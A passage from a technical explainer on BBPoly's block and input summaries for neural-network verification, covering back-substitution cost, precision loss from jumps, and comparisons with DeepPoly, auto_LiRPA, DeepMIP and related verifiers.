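for every input in the region, where the tᵢ are the neurons at the end of an earlier block. The summary bounds each of them by Lᵢ ≤ tᵢ ≤ Uᵢ, where Lᵢ and Uᵢ are expressions over the block's start. If wᵢ is positive, then wᵢ·tᵢ ≤ wᵢ·Uᵢ. If wᵢ is negative, multiplying by it reverses the inequality, so wᵢ·tᵢ ≤ wᵢ·Lᵢ. Adding up all the terms gives a valid upper bound on y over the block's start.

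Singh and colleagues use this argument to prove that DeepPoly's layer-by-layer substitution is correct. They start from the exact weighted sum and show that each substitution keeps the bound valid. The argument only requires the inserted expressions to be valid bounds, however many layers they span, so it also covers jumps.

The summary is valid for the same reason, since BBPoly builds it by back-substitution inside the block. Its ReLU lines are valid because they rest on concrete bounds the verifier had already computed from the input region. Each landing point then gives a valid pair of concrete bounds, and the tightest of these bounds are valid too. Jumps therefore can't make BBPoly prove a false property, though they can stop it from proving some true ones.

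### Stopping after τ steps

The trace can stop at any landing point and still give a valid bound, so the step limit τ can end it early. Stopping early may loosen the bounds, although Zhong and colleagues found that later steps tighten them less and less.

Plain DeepPoly can also stop early, but each of its steps crosses only one layer. In BBPoly, a jump over a block and a single-layer substitution each count as one step, so back-substitution can reach further back within the same step limit.

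To see the difference, take a network with nine affine layers and σ = 3, whose third block runs from ReLU layer 6 to affine layer 9. The algorithm counts affine and ReLU layers separately. Here is the trace of affine layer 8, next to a trace that goes layer by layer:

| Steps | BBPoly's substitution | BBPoly lands on | Layer-by-layer trace lands on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | ReLU 7 | ReLU 7 |
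| 1 | the lines of ReLU 7 | affine 7 | affine 7 |
| 2 | the weighted sums of affine 7 | ReLU 6, the start of block 3 | ReLU 6 |
| 3 | the lines of ReLU 6 | affine 6, the end of block 2 | affine 6 |
| 4 | the summary of block 2 | ReLU 3, the start of block 2 | ReLU 5 |
| 5 | the lines of ReLU 3 | affine 3, the end of block 1 | affine 5 |
| 6 | the summary of block 1 | the input | ReLU 4 |

Without a limit, BBPoly reaches the input in six steps, while the layer-by-layer trace needs 14. With a limit of τ = 4, BBPoly stops at ReLU layer 3 and the layer-by-layer trace stops at ReLU layer 5.

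How much a limit of four helps depends on where in its block a layer is. The trace of affine layer 7 begins at ReLU layer 6, so it can use two of its four steps for jumps:

| Traced layer | BBPoly stops at | Layer-by-layer trace stops at |
|---|---|---|
| Affine 7 | the input | ReLU 4 |
| Affine 8 | ReLU 3 | ReLU 5 |
| Affine 9 | ReLU 6 | ReLU 6 |

Affine layer 9 gains nothing, because it is the last layer of its block and back-substitution from it takes all four steps to reach the block's start.

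The same happens at affine layer 6. Its trace stops at the start of block 2, so its concrete bounds may be looser than a longer trace would give. Those bounds determine the lines for ReLU layer 6, which every trace from block 3 must cross to enter block 2. A tight limit thus restricts the search for cancellations most at the layers just before the cuts.

BBPoly's step limit treats all neurons in a layer alike. GPUPoly, by Müller and colleagues, instead stops tracing a neuron as soon as its bounds show that the following ReLU always outputs zero or always passes its input through. The ReLU bounds are then exact, so further tracing can't improve them. GPUPoly continues tracing the remaining neurons towards the input. BBPoly's limit also stops the trace for neurons whose sign is still uncertain, even though a longer trace could have improved their ReLU bounds.

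Kouvaros and colleagues use a shortcut similar to a jump for the same purpose. At a landing point, they substitute stored bounds written in terms of the network's input, which takes the expression back to the input in one step. If the result determines how a ReLU neuron behaves, they stop tracing that neuron. Otherwise they discard the result, which is typically looser than that of a full trace, and continue layer by layer. BBPoly, by contrast, doesn't return to the skipped layers after a jump.

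### Counting the expensive steps

The cost of a trace depends mainly on how many affine layers and blocks it crosses, since ReLU layers are cheap by comparison. In a fully connected network with N neurons per layer, a jump takes about N³ multiplications, the same as crossing a single affine layer, because each coefficient meets either the lower or the upper half of the summary. (This assumes that the implementation skips zeros. Otherwise the two products M₁⁺·B and M₁⁻·A double the work.)

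Layer k starts with an expression over the ReLU layer before it, so a layer-by-layer trace has k − 1 affine layers to cross. Over n layers, that makes n(n − 1)/2 expensive steps. With jumps, a layer crosses at most σ − 1 affine layers in its own block and then makes one jump for each earlier block. If σ divides n, the total is

½·n·(σ + n/σ − 2).

With τ = 4 and σ = 3, no layer needs more than two expensive steps, because every second step crosses a ReLU layer. The totals for three network depths are:

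| Affine layers | Layer by layer | Jumps, no limit | Jumps, τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 | 18 | 14 |
| 18 | 153 | 63 | 32 |
| 36 | 630 | 234 | 68 |

Without a limit, jumps reduce the work in very deep networks by a factor of nearly σ, but the work still grows with the square of the depth. Zhong and colleagues therefore give the same complexity, O(n²·N³), for DeepPoly and for BBPoly without a limit. A fixed limit reduces this to O(n·N³), so a network twice as deep takes about twice as long.

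With a limit of four steps, a layer-by-layer trace requires almost the same linear amount of computation as one that jumps over blocks. Without the limit, it would need 69 computationally intensive steps for 36 layers. The advantage of jumping under a fixed limit is therefore that most traces cover more distance in the same number of steps.

The number of computationally heavy steps also depends on the block size σ, and without a limit, the formula gives the fewest when σ is close to the square root of n. For 36 affine layers, blocks of six need 180 of these steps, compared with 234 for blocks of three. Running times in convolutional networks follow these counts less closely, because a block summary there has more nonzero coefficients than a single layer.

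## Summaries written over the network's input

With block summaries, a complete trace still makes one jump for every earlier block, so traces get longer as the network gets deeper. BBPoly therefore also offers input summaries, which bound each neuron at the end of a block by two linear expressions in the network's input. When a later trace reaches the end of that block, it can reach the input in one jump, however deep the block is.

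### Building each summary from the previous one

The first block starts at the input, so its block summary is already an input summary. For every later block, BBPoly combines the new block's bounds with the previous block's input summary:

1. It traces the block's last affine layer back to the ReLU layer at the block's start, one layer at a time.
2. It crosses that ReLU layer using the ordinary ReLU lines, which brings it to the end of the previous block.
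3. It replaces the neurons there with their bounds from the previous input summary.
4. It stores the resulting expressions as the new block's input summary.

Step 3 uses the same formula as a jump between blocks, M₂ = M₁⁺·B + M₁⁻·A, but A and B have one column for each input value instead of one for each neuron at the start of the previous block. As with block summaries, storing the result takes hardly any extra computation.

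In the example network, the first block ends at x7 and x8. Suppose the remaining layers, from x9 and x10 to x11 and x12, form a short second block. Its block summary is exact: x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 and x12 = x10. Its input summary is looser:

| Neuron | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| x11 | 2.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 | 0.75·x1 + 0.75·x2 + 4.5 |
| x12 | 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1 | −0.25·x1 + 0.75·x2 + 1.5 |

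BBPoly can now delete the first block's summary, since no later trace will stop at x7 and x8.

### Changes to the main loop

Zhong and colleagues' algorithm for input summaries differs from the main loop in three ways. A jump takes the trace to the network's input, where it ends, whereas a block summary takes it only to the start of the block. BBPoly stores the new summary when the trace from the block's last layer reaches the input. The algorithm also has no step limit τ.

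The limit was meant to stop traces from growing with the depth of the network. With input summaries, a trace crosses only the layers of its own block and then jumps to the input, so a block of ℓ layers needs at most ℓ + 1 steps. In a network with 36 affine layers and σ = 3, back-substitution from the last affine layer reaches the input in six steps. With block summaries it would need 26 steps, and with a limit of τ = 4 it would get no further than the start of its own block.

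The running time therefore grows in proportion to the depth, as it does for block summaries with a fixed limit, but every trace now reaches the input.

### What stays in memory

Once BBPoly finishes an input summary, it can delete all earlier summaries and the symbolic bounds of the layers before the block's end. With block summaries, it has to keep every summary because a later trace might pass through all of them.

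The size of an input summary depends on the number of input values. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, one matrix of coefficients over this input has about 31 million entries. If the matrix were written over another layer of 10,000 neurons instead of the input, it would have 100 million entries.

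Each summary needs two of these matrices, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper bounds. Suppose a fully connected network has 12 blocks and every hidden layer has 10,000 neurons. When BBPoly reaches the last block, the 11 earlier block summaries have about 2.1 billion coefficients, or 8 gigabytes at four bytes per coefficient. A single input summary has 61 million coefficients, or a quarter of a gigabyte.

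Input summaries aren't always smaller than summaries over another layer. In an MNIST network with 200 neurons per layer, a matrix over the 784 pixels has 156,800 entries, while a matrix over another layer has 40,000. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so a layer of 10,000 neurons would need about 1.5 billion entries per matrix.

Input summaries also lose some of the benefit of a convolutional network's sparse connections. For a block of three 3 × 3 convolutional layers with stride 1, a block summary involves only a 7 × 7 patch per neuron, but the patch behind an input summary grows with each block. After 16 such layers, a neuron in the middle of a 32 × 32 image depends on every pixel.

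Only inputs that can change need a column, because fixed ones can go into the constant term. If an attacker could change only a 2 × 2 patch of a greyscale image, four columns would be enough.

### Forward bound propagation

The idea of bounding neurons in terms of the network's input predates BBPoly. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that computes linear bounds for many kinds of networks. Its backward mode is the back-substitution that DeepPoly and CROWN use. Its forward mode starts at the input and computes each layer's linear bounds over the input from those of the previous layer.

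Suppose the neurons h of one layer have the bounds L(x) ≤ h ≤ U(x) over the input x, and the next layer computes W·h + b. If W⁺ and W⁻ contain the positive and negative weights, the forward mode gives the next layer the upper bound

W⁺·U(x) + W⁻·L(x) + b.

The lower bound swaps U and L. Propagating bounds through an affine layer in this direction requires choosing between lower and upper bounds, whereas an affine step is exact in backward mode.

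BBPoly with input summaries lies between the two modes. If σ = 1, every block has one affine layer, and BBPoly computes each layer's input bounds from those of the layer before, as the forward mode does. It also collects concrete bounds at the layers in between. If a single block covers the whole network, BBPoly makes no jumps and traces every layer back as DeepPoly does. Larger blocks therefore move the method closer to DeepPoly but make the traces longer.

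auto_LiRPA can also combine the modes. To avoid a separate backward pass for every layer that needs concrete bounds, Xu and colleagues suggest getting these bounds from a cheaper method and running a backward pass only from the output. The cheaper method can be the forward mode or interval bound propagation, which passes on only a range for each neuron.

They tested the first combination on a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The network classified sentences as positive or negative, and an attacker could replace words with synonyms. The forward mode alone verified 60.6% of test sentences as correctly classified and robust to one replacement, and adding the backward pass raised this to 65.0%. For up to six replacements, the figures were 35.0% and 38.7%. Interval bound propagation verified 0.6% in both cases. On an LSTM, an older type of text network, the forward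 mode verified 0% with or without the backward pass.

### Choosing a bound too early

Like the forward mode, input summaries lose precision because they choose between the lower and upper bound for each neuron before taking into account how later layers combine those neurons.

To see this, add another layer to the example network. Neither x11 nor x12 is ever negative, so a ReLU layer leaves them unchanged. After it comes a new affine neuron d = x11 − x12. With block summaries, the trace first goes back to x9 and x10:

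d = (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10 = x9 + 1.

The two x10 terms cancel before the verifier has to replace x10 with a bound. Since x9 lies between 0 and 3, d lies between 1 and 4.

With the input summary, the trace goes directly from x11 and x12 to the input. An upper bound on d needs the upper bound on x11 and the lower bound on x12:

d ≤ (0.75·x1 + 0.75·x2 + 4.5) − (0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1) = 0.25·x1 − 0.75·x2 + 5.5 ≤ 6.5.

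Both x11 and x12 depend on x10. The upper bound on x11 uses the upper ReLU line for x10, while the lower bound on x12 uses the lower one. x10 has only one value for any given input, but the input summary no longer contains x10, so its terms cannot cancel.

The lower bound on d has the same problem and falls to −5. The ranges of x11 and x12 alone limit d to between −1 and 6, so those are the best bounds BBPoly can find this way:

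| Method | Bounds on d |
|---|---|
| Chain of block summaries | 1 to 4 |
| Input summary | −1 to 6 |

The original network's robustness property was that x11 − x12 stays above zero. The chain of block summaries proves this property, but the input summary doesn't.

Block summaries also fix some choices early, but only for the unstable neurons inside the block. An input summary fixes these choices for all unstable neurons between the input and the end of the block, and the precision lost depends on the relaxation gaps of those neurons. A trace with input summaries also skips all the layers in earlier blocks, where BBPoly might have found a tighter concrete bound.

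For these reasons, input summaries usually give looser bounds than a chain of block summaries without a step limit. With a low limit, input summaries can give tighter bounds because the trace may stop far from the input. On three residual networks, input summaries verified at least as many images as block summaries with a limit of four steps.

### Mixing directions in Transformers

Where the verifier switches direction can matter a lot in transformers. In their self-attention layers, the output for each word depends on every word in the sentence, so a backward trace through such a layer has to follow every pair of words. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, avoid this with a scheme that closely resembles input summaries.

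One method works forwards to compute linear bounds on each self-attention layer's outputs in terms of the input. To bound a later layer, it traces backwards to the nearest self-attention layer, then substitutes that layer's bounds to reach the input directly. For a sentence of n words and a network of m sublayers, this reduces the number of coefficient matrices from the order of m²·n² to m²·n. The input consists of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. The matrices over the input need columns only for the words that an attacker can change, so the method works best when there are few such words.

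Shi and colleagues compared this mixed method with purely forward and purely backward versions on two collections of texts, Yelp reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The attacker could change one word's embedding by a limited Euclidean distance. The table gives the average distance for which each method could prove that the classification stays the same, and the computing time:

| Method | Yelp distance | Yelp time | SST distance | SST time |
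|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.599 | 12.4 s | 0.366 | 12.6 s |
| Backward | 0.947 | 140.4 s | 0.439 | 178.8 s |
| Mixed | 0.946 | 26.0 s | 0.439 | 24.3 s |

The mixed method was five to seven times faster than the backward one and lost almost no precision. The forward method took about half as long as the mixed one, but certified distances 37% smaller on Yelp and 17% smaller on SST. These results are encouraging for input summaries, but the paper's main experiments used Transformers with at most three layers, so errors had few chances to build up from one summary to the next. In a network with 12 blocks, the last summary would build on 11 earlier ones.

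### What current tools use

Leading verifiers still mostly work backwards. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues say the simplest and tightest approach is to run a separate backward pass for each layer that needs concrete bounds. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, another leading verifier, both now use auto_LiRPA to compute bounds.

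Luna, their own tool, offers interval bound propagation, CROWN and α-CROWN, but no forward linear mode. It first runs a quick interval pass, then skips the backward pass for any layer shown to have no unstable neurons. Users can also run only the final backward pass, which is faster but gives looser bounds.

α-CROWN, the version of CROWN with tuned slopes, benefits from working backwards in another way. It searches for the slopes of the lower ReLU lines that give the tightest final bound. LeCates and Wu note that the best slopes for a lower bound on the output may differ from the best ones for an upper bound, so Luna tunes them separately. A stored summary has its slopes built in. To tune them for a particular output, the verifier would have to recompute the summary.

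## How much precision each jump loses

When a block has a single ReLU layer, a short calculation gives the exact loss of precision from jumping over the block with a block summary. The loss comes from inner neurons that raise a later bound through one of the block's outputs and lower it through another.

### A formula for the simplest block

Take a block with two affine layers and one ReLU layer between them, like the one from x1 and x2 to x7 and x8. Call its inner ReLU neurons rᵢ and its end neurons tⱼ. Each end neuron is a weighted sum of the inner ones,

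tⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ·rᵢ,

and each inner neuron lies between its two ReLU lines, Lᵢ ≤ rᵢ ≤ Uᵢ, with a relaxation gap of Uᵢ − Lᵢ. A trace from a later layer reaches the end of the block with an upper bound of the form c₀ + Σⱼ cⱼ·tⱼ.

The neuron rᵢ enters this bound once through every end neuron, and its contribution through tⱼ has the coefficient cⱼ·Wⱼᵢ. A layer-by-layer trace adds up these coefficients and then picks one line for rᵢ, according to the sign of the total. A jump picks a line for each contribution, according to the sign of its coefficient, and then adds up the results.

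For a term p·rᵢ, a single expression gives the bound that the sign rule picks, whether p is positive or negative:

p·rᵢ ≤ ½·p·(Uᵢ + Lᵢ) + ½·|p|·(Uᵢ − Lᵢ).

The layer-by-layer trace uses this once for each inner neuron, with p = Σⱼ cⱼ·Wⱼᵢ. The jump uses it once for each contribution, with p = cⱼ·Wⱼᵢ, and sums the results over j. The terms with Uᵢ + Lᵢ come out the same either way, so only the absolute values differ. The jump's upper bound therefore exceeds the layer-by-layer one by

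Σᵢ ½·(Σⱼ |cⱼ·Wⱼᵢ| − |Σⱼ cⱼ·Wⱼᵢ|)·(Uᵢ − Lᵢ).

The block's first affine layer adds nothing to this loss, because affine steps are exact. The same formula gives the drop in a lower bound, using the lower bound's coefficients.

If the positive contributions of rᵢ add up to P and the negative ones to −Q, the expression in brackets equals (P + Q) − |P − Q|, which is twice the smaller of P and Q. The precision lost at each inner neuron is therefore its relaxation gap times the smaller of P and Q.

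The loss is zero for a stable neuron, whose two lines coincide. It is also zero when all of a neuron's contributions have the same sign, since then either P or Q is zero. This is always the case for an expression that involves only one end neuron. In the example network, x12 depends on the block only through x8, so jumping gives the same expression as going layer by layer.

### Three bounds on x11

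The output x11 depends on both end neurons. Its upper bound reaches the end of the block as x7 + 0.5·x8 + 2, where x7 = x5 + x6 and x8 = x5 − x6. The contributions of x5 are 1 and 0.5, so they agree. Those of x6 are 1 and −0.5, and the smaller of the two sizes is 0.5. The relaxation gap on x6 is

(0.5·x4 + 1) − x4 = 1 − 0.5·x4,

so the formula gives an extra 0.5 − 0.25·x4.

To check this, trace x11 back without the jump. Adding up the contributions first gives 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2, and the upper lines for x5 and x6 turn this into

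x11 ≤ 0.75·x3 + 0.25·x4 + 4 = x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4 ≤ 5.5.

The jump gave the bound 0.75·x1 + 0.75·x2 + 4.5, which has a maximum of 6. Subtracting the other bound from it leaves 0.5 − 0.25·(x1 − x2), as predicted. This difference varies between 0 and 1 over the region. Both bounds are largest at x1 = x2 = 1, where x4 is 0 and the difference is 0.5.

The exact maximum of x11 is 5. Apart from the constant 1, x11 equals the larger of 2·x5 and x5 + x6. The former is at most 4 and the latter at most 2, and x1 = x2 = 1 reaches the limit. At that input, the real value of x6 is 0, and the three calculations treat it differently:

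| Method | Value used for x6 at x1 = x2 = 1 | Upper bound on x11 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 5 |
| Layer by layer | 1 | 5.5 |
| Jump | 1 inside x7, 0 inside x8 | 6 |

The layer-by-layer trace overestimates x6 but uses the same value for it throughout, whereas the jump uses two incompatible values of x6 at once. The network would satisfy a specification requiring x11 ≤ 5.7, but the verifier could prove this only without the jump.

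Conflicts like this should be common in wide, fully connected layers. Suppose an inner neuron feeds 200 end neurons, and its contributions have equal size and random signs. If each contribution has size 1, the absolute values add up to 200, while the signed total typically has a magnitude of only about 11. The relaxation gap then counts about 18 times as much in the jump as in the layer-by-layer trace. This is only a rough guide, because trained weights aren't random and many end neurons drop out of the expression when their ReLU line is 0.

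Shi and colleagues describe a similar effect in an appendix that compares forward and backward bounds. Carrying a gap forwards through an affine layer multiplies it by the absolute values of the weights, and they say it can then grow quickly because the weights of a typical feedforward layer are large enough to amplify it. In the backward direction, the weights keep their signs, so they can partly cancel. A jump over a block shares some of the forward method's weakness because it combines bounds the verifier has already computed separately for each end neuron.

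### The layers a jump skips

The formula leaves out the layers inside the block, where a layer-by-layer trace sometimes finds its tightest bound.

The lower bound on x11, written in terms of x7 and x8, is x7 + x8 + 1, which can fall to −1. One layer further back, x6 cancels and the expression becomes 2·x5 + 1, which is at least 1 because x5 is a ReLU output and can't be negative. The next step replaces x5 with its lower line x3, which drops the constraint x5 ≥ 0, and the bound is −3 from there on. The best bound therefore comes from the ReLU layer inside the block, but a jump skips that layer and goes directly from −1 to −4.

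By luck, the verifier loses no precision in this case, since the ranges of x9 and x10 had already given a lower bound of 1. BBPoly keeps the concrete ranges of x5 and x6 after it deletes their symbolic bounds, but a later trace can't use these ranges unless it has an expression over x5 and x6 to put them into.

### How looser bounds spread

A loose bound on one layer also affects later layers because the concrete bounds determine which neurons are stable and which linear bounds the next layers get (*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, 2026).

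Suppose the example network continues with a neuron that computes ReLU(x11 − 5.7). With the layer-by-layer bound of 5.5, the input to this ReLU is at most −0.2, so the verifier can prove that the output is always zero, and there is no relaxation gap. With the jump's bound of 6, the input appears to range from −4.7 to 0.3, so the neuron counts as unstable. The analysis allows the output to reach 0.3, although it is always zero in the real network. The jump therefore creates a relaxation gap that affects every later trace through this neuron.

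Neurons that were already unstable get wider gaps between their two lines. If a neuron's computed range grows from [−1, 1] to [−2, 2], the largest gap doubles, and the area between the lines grows from 1 to 4. These gaps are factors in the loss formula, so the next jump over the neuron also loses more precision.

BBPoly computes the same bounds as DeepPoly for layers in the first block, because no block summary is complete when it analyzes them. Precision loss begins at the first affine layer of the second block and can build up in later layers.

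### Blocks with more than one ReLU layer inside

BBPoly's usual block of three affine layers contains two ReLU layers. The conflict at the later one has the same cause as before. An inner neuron feeds several end neurons, and the summary sets that neuron's lines separately for each of them. Each end neuron's expression then continues back to the earlier ReLU layer with its own coefficients, and the same conflict can occur there. A layer-by-layer trace carries only one combined expression for the neuron it is bounding, so it may be able to cancel terms at both layers.

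The closed formula doesn't extend to this case. Upper and lower ReLU lines usually have different slopes, so the choices at the later layer change the coefficients at the earlier one. The two methods therefore have different totals at the earlier layer, and the terms with Uᵢ + Lᵢ no longer match.

The jump may not give the looser bound in every case. A weaker expression can happen to have coefficients that suit the remaining ReLU lines better, just as x8 had a tighter bound before back-substitution than after it. With many neurons, though, such accidents probably matter much less than the repeated conflicts.

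### A network with nine layers

How much this costs in practice depends on the network. Zhong and colleagues found the largest losses on a fully connected MNIST classifier with nine affine layers, eight of them with 200 neurons and the last with ten. They took the first 100 test images, of which the network classifies 97 correctly, and counted how many each method could verify. They also varied the block size on this network, and the table shows the results with block summaries and no step limit:

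| ε | DeepPoly | σ = 3 | σ = 4 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 92 | 74 | 83 | 88 |
| 0.01 | 67 | 18 | 29 | 37 |
| 0.015 | 29 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.02 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.025 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At ε = 0.01, blocks of three lose 49 of DeepPoly's 67 proofs, leaving 18. Without jumps, DeepPoly drops to 29 proofs at ε = 0.015 and 8 at ε = 0.02, so jumping here loses about as many proofs as raising ε to between 0.015 and 0.02. At ε = 0.005, where the relaxation gaps should be smaller, blocks of three lose 18 of 92 proofs.

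Larger blocks lose less. Counting the jumps suggests why, if the layers left over at the end form a shorter block:

| Block size | Layers traced without a jump | Layers with one jump | Layers with two jumps | Expensive steps | Time per image at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 3 | 1 to 3 | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 | 18 | 3.170 s |
| σ = 4 | 1 to 4 | 5 to 8 | 9 | 18 | 3.174 s |
| σ = 5 | 1 to 5 | 6 to 9 | none | 20 | 3.047 s |
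| DeepPoly | 1 to 9 | none | none | 36 | 3.598 s |

With blocks of five, the verifier traces more than half of the layers exactly as DeepPoly does, and no trace makes more than one jump. Each jump crosses more ReLU layers than with blocks of three, but on this network making fewer jumps evidently helps more than making shorter ones. A single jump for each of the last four layers still reduces the number of proofs from 67 to 37.

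Blocks of five were more precise than blocks of three and also slightly faster at every perturbation size. Blocks of four took practically the same time as blocks of three at ε = 0.01. The counts of time-consuming steps explain why the times are so close. Blocks of five may be slightly faster because their bounds are tighter. Every method, including DeepPoly, takes longer as ε grows and more neurons become unstable, so keeping more neurons stable should save some work.

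None of the block sizes saved much time on this network. At ε = 0.01, blocks of three took 12% less time than DeepPoly, less than half a second per image, and blocks of five took 15% less. For a network this small, DeepPoly is the better choice.

The results with input summaries fit the same explanation. When σ = 5, the only jump is over the first block, whose block summary is already an input summary, so the two methods should agree. Both verify 88, 37, 9 and 2 images at the four smallest perturbation sizes. When σ = 4, the methods can differ only in the ninth layer, and their counts differ by one image at ε = 0.005. When σ = 3, they can differ in three layers, and input summaries verify 66 images instead of 74 at ε = 0.005 and 12 instead of 18 at ε = 0.01.

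Larger blocks are not always more precise. With σ = 1, a block has no ReLU layer inside, so its summary is exact, and chaining such summaries gives the same result as DeepPoly. With σ = 9, the whole network is one block and there are no jumps, so the result again matches DeepPoly. Precision therefore has to fall and then rise again between these two sizes. Zhong and colleagues call their test of block sizes preliminary. It covers three sizes on one network, and all three may lie in the range where precision rises with block size.

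On most of the other fully connected and convolutional networks tested, blocks of three came much closer to DeepPoly. Those networks have six affine layers, so no trace makes more than one jump and the loss can build up over only three layers.

### Tighter summaries

Zhong and colleagues attribute the poor result on the nine-layer network to summaries that don't capture the relationship between a block's start and end precisely enough. For future work, they propose tightening the summaries and choosing block sizes for each network.

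The loss formula offers some guidance for choosing the cuts. The coefficients cⱼ come from later layers, so they aren't available in advance. But by the time the verifier reaches the end of a possible block, it has already computed the relaxation gaps inside. It could extend a block across layers where most neurons are stable, since jumping over those layers loses little precision, and choose cuts more carefully where there are many wide gaps.

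A summary could also keep a few inner neurons as extra variables. If the summary of the example block kept x6, the bounds would be x7 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1 + x6 and x8 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1 − x6. The x6 terms could then partly cancel after the jump, before the verifier replaces x6 with a linear bound, and the upper bound on x11 would be 5.5 again. Each extra variable adds a column to the summary and a set of symbolic bounds that must stay in memory, so keeping a neuron would make sense only if its gap is large.

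*On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu and colleagues, 2022) suggests another way to tighten a summary. It studies the error that builds up when back-substitution adds the bounds of several ReLU neurons, though it doesn't use blocks. One of its examples is a neuron identical to x7.

The upper lines on x5 and x6 are each exact at both ends of their range, but never both at the same input. At x1 = x2 = 1, the line on x5 is exact and the line on x6 is 1 too high. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the reverse is true. The sum of the two lines, x1 + 2, is therefore at least 1 above x7 everywhere in the region. Zelazny and colleagues call this a detached bound. Subtracting the smallest error, 1, gives x7 ≤ x1 + 1, which is still valid and has a maximum of 2, the true maximum of x7.

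Their method, DeepMIP, makes this correction at every ReLU layer that a trace crosses. It uses a mixed-integer programming solver, an exact optimiser that can handle the on-or-off behaviour of ReLUs, to find the smallest possible error at that layer, then subtracts that error from the upper bound. Ordinary back-substitution in effect uses zero as the smallest error, which is safe but often too cautious. Each problem involves a single ReLU layer and is usually quick to solve. But deeper neurons require more of them, so the experiments use MiniMIP, a faster version that solves only the problem for the layer nearest the input.

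Putting the corrected bound into the block summary has a striking effect on the example. The jump now gives

x11 ≤ (x1 + 1) + 0.5·(−0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1) + 2 = 0.75·x1 + 0.75·x2 + 3.5 ≤ 5,

which is the exact maximum and better than the 5.5 from an ordinary layer-by-layer trace. The conflict over x6 is still there, but at x1 = x2 = 1 the correction happens to remove all of the error. A larger network wouldn't be so obliging. Still, block summaries have one advantage for this kind of correction: the verifier would run the solver once for each summary bound, and every later trace that jumps over the block would benefit.

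In one experiment, Zelazny and colleagues used a nine-layer MNIST network with the same number of neurons as the one above, from the same public repository. They tried to verify the first 1,000 test images at ε = 0.015, comparing MiniMIP with PRIMA and their own implementation of α-CROWN. MiniMIP adds the error correction to this α-CROWN implementation, while PRIMA computes joint bounds on groups of ReLU neurons.

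| Method | Images verified out of 1,000 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 308 | 257 s |
| PRIMA | 600 | 462 s |
| MiniMIP | 625 | 1,121 s |

The share verified by α-CROWN is close to DeepPoly's 29 out of 100 at the same ε, although the sets of images differ in size. MiniMIP verifies twice as many, so ordinary back-substitution is far from exact on this network even before any jump makes it looser. BBPoly with blocks of three verified 3 images out of 100, but it took about 3.5 seconds per image, compared with almost 19 minutes for MiniMIP on a different machine.

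More recent work from the same group spends the extra effort on only a few neurons. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, select two or three unstable neurons from one layer at a time and compute bounds on their weighted sums and differences. In the example, such a bound could be

x5 + x6 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 1,

where adding the two separate lines would give a constant of 2. Over the inputs, this is the same x1 + 1 as before. The number of combinations grows quickly, from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four, which is why they stop at three.

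To choose the neurons, they adapted a rule that branch-and-bound verifiers use to decide where to split. The rule estimates how the output's range would change if a given neuron were fixed as active or inactive, and favours the layer whose neurons have the highest total score. They added the method to Marabou, a complete verifier that normally uses DeepPoly's bounds, and applied it only to the first round of bounds, before any splitting.

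On 344 robustness questions about small MNIST networks, Marabou solved 301 with the new bounds and 202 with DeepPoly's alone. On a network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, the numbers were 98 and 33 out of 100. A version that computed joint bounds for nearly all unstable neurons solved only 94 of the 344 questions, because it often timed out. These counts include questions Marabou solved by splitting after the first round, so they don't measure the bounds in isolation. Shmuel and Katz also don't compare their method with DeepMIP.

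In BBPoly, the verifier would have to add joint bounds of this kind while building a summary, because later traces never reach the inner neurons.

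## Measured savings in time and memory, and the proofs given up for them

The number of matrix products that jumps save can be calculated from the network's depth and the block size alone. The time saved and the proofs lost also depend on the network's width and training, so they have to be measured in experiments.

### Matrix products in a 60-layer network

Each affine layer that a trace crosses costs one matrix product, and so does each jump. For blocks of three affine layers, the totals are:

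| Method | 60 affine layers | 120 affine layers |
|---|---|---|
| Layer by layer | 1,770 | 7,140 |
| Block summaries, no limit | 630 | 2,460 |
| Block summaries, τ = 4 | 116 | 236 |
| Input summaries | 117 | 237 |

With summaries of either kind, the three traces that start in a block cross zero, one and two affine layers before leaving it, which takes three products per block, or 60 for the 20 blocks. The remaining steps are jumps. With block summaries, each trace makes one jump if it starts in the second block, two if it starts in the third, and 19 if it starts in the last, for a total of 3·(1 + 2 + … + 19) = 570 jumps. With input summaries, every trace that starts outside the first block makes one jump, for a total of 57.

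For 60 layers, block summaries alone reduce the work by a factor of 2.8, already close to the maximum of σ = 3. The work still grows as O(n²·N³), and doubling the depth from 60 to 120 layers multiplies it by 3.9.

This assumes a fixed block size. If the block size σ grew in proportion to the square root of n, the number of products would grow as n^1.5. In the 60-layer network, blocks of six reduce the number of products from 630 to 420.

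A step limit and input summaries each reduce the computation to O(n·N³). Input summaries require ½·n·(σ + 1) − σ products in total. The bound of N³ per product holds only if the input has no more values than a layer has neurons, because a jump to the input takes N² operations per input value.

### Networks with six hidden layers

Zhong and colleagues tested BBPoly against DeepPoly on a machine with a 24-core CPU and 64 GB of memory. For each network, they took the first 100 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, kept those the network classified correctly, and allowed three hours per image. They counted an image as unverified if its analysis timed out.

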